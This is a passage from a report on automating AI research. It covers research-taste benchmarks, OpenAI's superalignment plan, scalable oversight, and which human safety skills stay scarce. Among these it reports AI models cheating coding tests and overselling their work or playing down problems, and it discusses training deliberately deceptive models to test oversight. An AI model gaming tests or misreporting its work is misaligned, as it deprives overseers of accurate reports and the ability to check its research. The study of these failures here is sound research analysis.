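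Scores from other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, gave the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 is only just distinguishable from chance. Its score rose from 48% when it reasoned briefly to 60% when it reasoned at length.

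Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that neatly answered the question behind them, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

The 77% figure makes the human results look more solid than they are. When the researchers scored proposals alone, they agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Requiring a two-point difference in scores raised it further. The 77% therefore describes unusually clear cases and is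 a poor guide to how well experts choose between two reasonable proposals, which is the harder and more common decision.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would generalise. Experiments could in principle settle these disagreements. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment would settle. Taste seems to be partly a measurable skill and partly a set of priorities, and a test based on agreement does not separate the two.

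Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could be right. Opinions about untested ideas are sometimes wrong. Kanke cites work by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out. The ten TASTE researchers also had only six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Matching them would be useful but would fall well short of the AI Futures Project's standard for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is the judgement of the very best people.

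### Training for taste

Several groups are trying to train research judgement directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes one model that predicts citations and another that learned to propose follow-up ideas with more potential impact than those of the baseline models. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used experimental results instead of citations to train small models to predict which of two ideas would perform better. The skill carried over to a dataset that others had built differently. This is encouraging because a laboratory that runs many experiments produces this kind of data.

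Training on people's preferences is harder when they disagree. One response is to learn a single person's taste. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) tests methods for this on seven researchers, using 15 of each person's comparisons for learning and holding back 10 for testing. But a model can learn the wrong thing from such examples. When Baig and colleagues put examples of researchers' preferences in the prompt, models often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a researcher liked.

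Scores based on finished papers have a similar weakness. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) has models rate papers in six disciplines and compares the ratings with an index built from publication data. Models generally did better when they had tools to look up such data, but the improvement may reflect access to the data more than taste.

### The order of automation

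The tests support the forecast that AI will master engineering before research taste, but they also suggest that it will acquire some parts of research taste before others. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems but did no better than chance on TASTE. The same model can be good at choosing the next experiment on a defined problem and bad at recognising which problem researchers would consider worth a few months of work. Companies seem to divide work between AI and people along similar lines. Kanke reports that METR examined agents inside four leading AI companies in early 2026 and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas. By October, according to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR still thought that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely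 on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

Noisy scoring could also explain part of this pattern by hiding some of AI's ability, since the tests where AI does worst have the least reliable scores. If experts agree on only 77% of selected pairs, a model with excellent judgement would probably not score much higher. Better scoring might therefore shrink the apparent gap between choosing experiments and choosing problems, or widen it if the best researchers are much better than the ten who took part in TASTE.

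Forecasts of how long the gap will last rest on an untested assumption. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's August settings. The chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that AI is improving as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments. Their test does not measure how well AI chooses problems, and TASTE has only one round of scores, nearly all too close to chance to show a trend.

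## The automated alignment researcher and the safety skills people would still supply

AI companies also hope to use automated researchers to make AI safe. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) sets out the best-known plan. It starts from the problem that people cannot reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so training methods that rely on human ratings will eventually stop working. OpenAI set up a team to solve this problem within four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

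The team's first goal was an *automated alignment researcher*, an AI system that does research on making AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend. It would be about as capable as a human researcher, and OpenAI would run it at enormous scale to work out how to align AI far smarter than people. First, OpenAI had to make sure it could rely on the automated researcher, in three steps:

1. Develop a training method for work that people find hard to judge. This relies on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for judging AI work that people cannot easily judge unaided, often with the help of other AI systems.
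2. Validate the trained model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Stress-test the process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods catch them.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike continued the work at Anthropic.

### What OpenAI expected to hand over

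Leike explained the plan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He expected AI to take over one type of task at a time across the whole team, rather than replace one employee after another. He thought AI would first take over implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, because everyone in the industry was trying to automate that work. Automating decisions about which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or what to do after finishing a paper, would take a special effort, which he saw as his team's job.

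Leike therefore expected automation to happen in roughly the same order as the AI Futures Project did, but he did not plan to leave research taste to people. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. By Amdahl's law, research can become at most 100 times faster if people still do 1% of the work, and at most 1,000 times faster if they do 0.1%. People would do the remaining tasks and try to understand, at a high level, what the AI was doing. Leike thought this might take very different skills from the ones his team had.

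People would also supply taste while training the AI. Leike suggested giving it small tasks, such as reading a new paper and proposing the next experiment. A person would then judge whether the proposal looked better than anything they could have thought of, so nobody would have to wait years for the research results. But the AI would learn to propose what looks promising to that person, which may not be what works.

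In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts of AI behaviour. He now thought that tasks like applying research taste might become the bottleneck.

### Whether judging research is easier than producing it

To trust an automated researcher, people have to be able to judge its work. Leike argues that judging work is easier than producing it. He points out that peer review takes much less effort than the research itself, and that computer scientists know many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. There are exceptions, and he notes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But he claims that the rule holds for academic research, including alignment research.

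The TASTE researchers often disagreed, but that is weak evidence against this claim because they were judging untested ideas, while Leike's main example is a finished paper with results to examine. TASTE is stronger evidence against training an AI on people's opinions of its next steps.

Judging research could also take too long, even if it is easier than doing the research. Leike imagined automated researchers doing thousands of years of work every week, overseen by a team that he did not expect to exceed 100 people. If judging a piece of research took 1% of the effort of producing it, a thousand years of research a week would need ten years of judging. That would occupy about 520 full-time reviewers, so a team of 100 would have to leave most of the judging to AI.

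Leike's simplest example of scalable oversight is a second AI that criticises the first one's work. People are bad at finding bugs in code, but they can usually confirm a bug once a critic points it out. Researchers can test the method by planting a subtle flaw in good work and measuring how often people find it with the critic's help. They can also train a model to tell the good version from the flawed one, then measure how often its written criticism leaves out flaws it can detect.

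Filan worried that this process might produce critics whose objections merely sound good. Leike called the concern valid and proposed training a deceptive model on purpose to test whether the oversight would catch it. He also described early trials in which people who could not code looked for bugs with AI help but did not know what to ask. Even with a good assistant, reviewers need some knowledge of the field.

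*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if the AI never tries to sabotage it. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria and that people misjudge in systematic ways. Examples include deciding what a test on a weak, safe model implies about a stronger one, and steering a body of research, which is a large part of taste. If developers train an AI on human ratings of such tasks, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people miss. The AI may also make mistakes that no human would make, or produce more research than people can review carefully.

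Combining the results is a further problem. Suppose that ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if the 10% comes from an assumption that all ten share, the chance is one in ten. Copies of one AI share their training, so they are especially likely to share assumptions. Existing methods of scalable oversight break a judgement into smaller ones, but Bowkis and colleagues say that none has a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

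Other sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists generally believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Safety researchers may not get that chance, because they could discover their mistake only after a dangerous AI has been released.

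This argument is mostly about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. But current models do show the relevant behavior. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems overselling their work and playing down problems, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check.

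Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures that benchmarks already measure. That option is often unavailable because, as Leike wrote in April 2026, most alignment research takes research taste to evaluate. He said this was why Anthropic had its automated researchers work on scalable oversight, where progress would let them take on vaguer problems. If he is right, people without taste can't judge most alignment research well, even though judging it may be easier than producing it.

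### Whether capabilities research would speed up first

An AI that can do safety research can probably also do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Mowshowitz (2023) made this objection in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, adding that flaws in each generation of AI could carry over to the next one it helps align. Leike replied to Filan that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so alignment would gain more if AI helped both equally. He also pointed out that training a new model takes months, during which safety researchers could use the existing one.

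AI probably won't help safety and capabilities research equally. In January 2026 a forecaster spent about a week estimating which research areas AI would make ten times faster first. The forecast scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then calculated a weighted sum for each area. Capabilities research came out ahead in most cases because it has clearer feedback, more data, stronger commercial backing and more engineering in its work. It also suffers less if the AI is secretly working against its developers. The main exception was finding better pretraining algorithms, which needs a lot of compute for experiments.

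The forecaster guessed the weights and scores, and warned that the result was sensitive to them. A reader replied that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs little taste. That research might need a lot if the next large advance is a new idea comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The forecaster agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant in that case.

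Safety research also may not speed up all at once. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to automate safety experiments alongside capabilities research, because the two need nearly the same abilities. He groups the choice of what to measure with theoretical work, which is harder to automate because researchers have no reliable signal of progress. AI could soon help safety researchers far more with improving a score than with choosing the right score to improve.

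### Which skills would stay scarce

How long a skill stays scarce depends on when AI acquires research taste and whether people can trust its work. The first three columns of the table assume they can.

| Skill | Taste comes years after coding | Taste comes within months | Both arrive together | AI does the research but people cannot trust it unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing experiments | Loses value first | Loses value first | Loses value with the rest | Useful for rerunning and inspecting AI work |
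| Choosing experiments | Scarce for years | Scarce for months | No longer scarce | Needed to steer research and decide what to recheck |
| Judging AI-produced research | Scarce for years | Scarce for months | No longer scarce | The scarcest skill |
| Framing problems with no agreed measure | The scarcest skill | Scarce for months, perhaps longer | People still say what they want from AI | Needed to define what would count as evidence of safety |
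| Directing many agents | Scarce for years | Scarce for months | Barely needed | Needed to organise the checking |

The entries on implementing, choosing and framing in the first column follow David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). The entries on choosing and judging in the last column follow Bowkis and colleagues, who expect people's role to become more like that of an organization that funds research and evaluates the results. The other entries are this report's inferences from the length of the gap and the purpose of each skill.

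**Implementing experiments.** In March 2026 Africa expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, and advised against hiring people mainly for it. But automated coding can make some engineers more valuable. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, gives the example of cash machines, which cut the number of tellers per American bank branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades before online banking reduced it. If AI similarly makes code less expensive to write, researchers could run many more safety experiments, each of which needs someone to specify the code and check that it does what the researcher meant.

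People also need to build tools and benchmarks for safety research before automated researchers can make good use of them. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that companies improve AI at capabilities research by giving it measurable tasks, and that safety researchers should build more such tasks for safety research. Africa also wants to hire people who can build research tools. The need for these tools is a good reason to employ engineers now, though AI will increasingly write them too.

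**Choosing experiments.** Africa did not expect AI to substantially automate research taste in the 18 months to September 2027. He thinks senior researchers with good taste become much more valuable as execution gets easier, because each decision directs more work. His argument is most convincing for experiments that use a lot of compute. When experiments use little, AI can make up for weaker taste by trying many ideas, as Chen and colleagues' agents did.

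**Judging AI-produced research.** *Automation collapse* distinguishes checking how systems trained with an AI-written algorithm behave from analysing the algorithm itself. The first calls for careful experiments and the second for theory. Both skills could stay valuable even after AI has better research taste than any person, because people would still need to check whether the AI is honest and reliable. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that the safety of very advanced AI may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. In that case, no one would be skilled enough to judge the research, even though human judges would be badly needed.

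**Framing problems that have no agreed measure.** Africa's examples include defining deception precisely enough to test for it and deciding what evidence would show that a model is not scheming. Three of his team's five research programmes had not yet found the right precise questions. AI can suggest twenty definitions, he says, but a person still has to recognise the one that captures the concern, so he expected AI to make this work only about twice as fast. He admits there is little quantitative evidence about how well AI does this work. A new way to check definitions against experiments could allow much of it to be automated quickly.

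**Directing many agents.** The best data come from ordinary coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude typically took five actions per instruction from a novice and twelve per instruction from an expert.

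Expertise here means knowing the task, whatever the person's job. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate to expert users. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time and other users 5% to 7%. A background in software mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

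For safety work, the findings suggest that an engineer who understands the safety problem will be more valuable than one who only codes well. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the sessions' output. The sessions also only show who does the planning today. Claude worked for longer between instructions when it made most of the planning decisions, so skill at directing agents may become less valuable as AI gets better at planning.

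### Whether there is time to learn taste

Research taste takes years to develop, and it may not stay scarce that long. At about three project results a year, someone who starts learning when AI takes over coding would get one result during the four-month gap in the original AI 2027 forecast, and three during the one-year gap in the later model. Even if automated engineering doubled those numbers, a beginner would have little time to apply the lessons. On these forecasts, most of the benefit would go to people who already have taste.

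Beginners may not need to become masters, since most of the advantage of expertise in Anthropic's coding sessions came from moving from novice to intermediate. That step is harder in safety research, which has fewer tests that people can use to find their mistakes.

A short period of scarcity could still matter a lot. According to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper disputes their assumption that more capable AI will make alignment research correspondingly more productive, citing structural barriers. If the forecasters are right, a few people could direct more research in those months than the field has done so far, and they would need to have developed their judgement beforehand.

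For someone starting now, learning to judge AI-produced research is probably safer than learning only to choose experiments. Reviewing finished work gives faster practice than waiting for one's own projects to succeed or fail. The skill would also stay useful if AI acquired excellent research taste before people had good reason to trust it.
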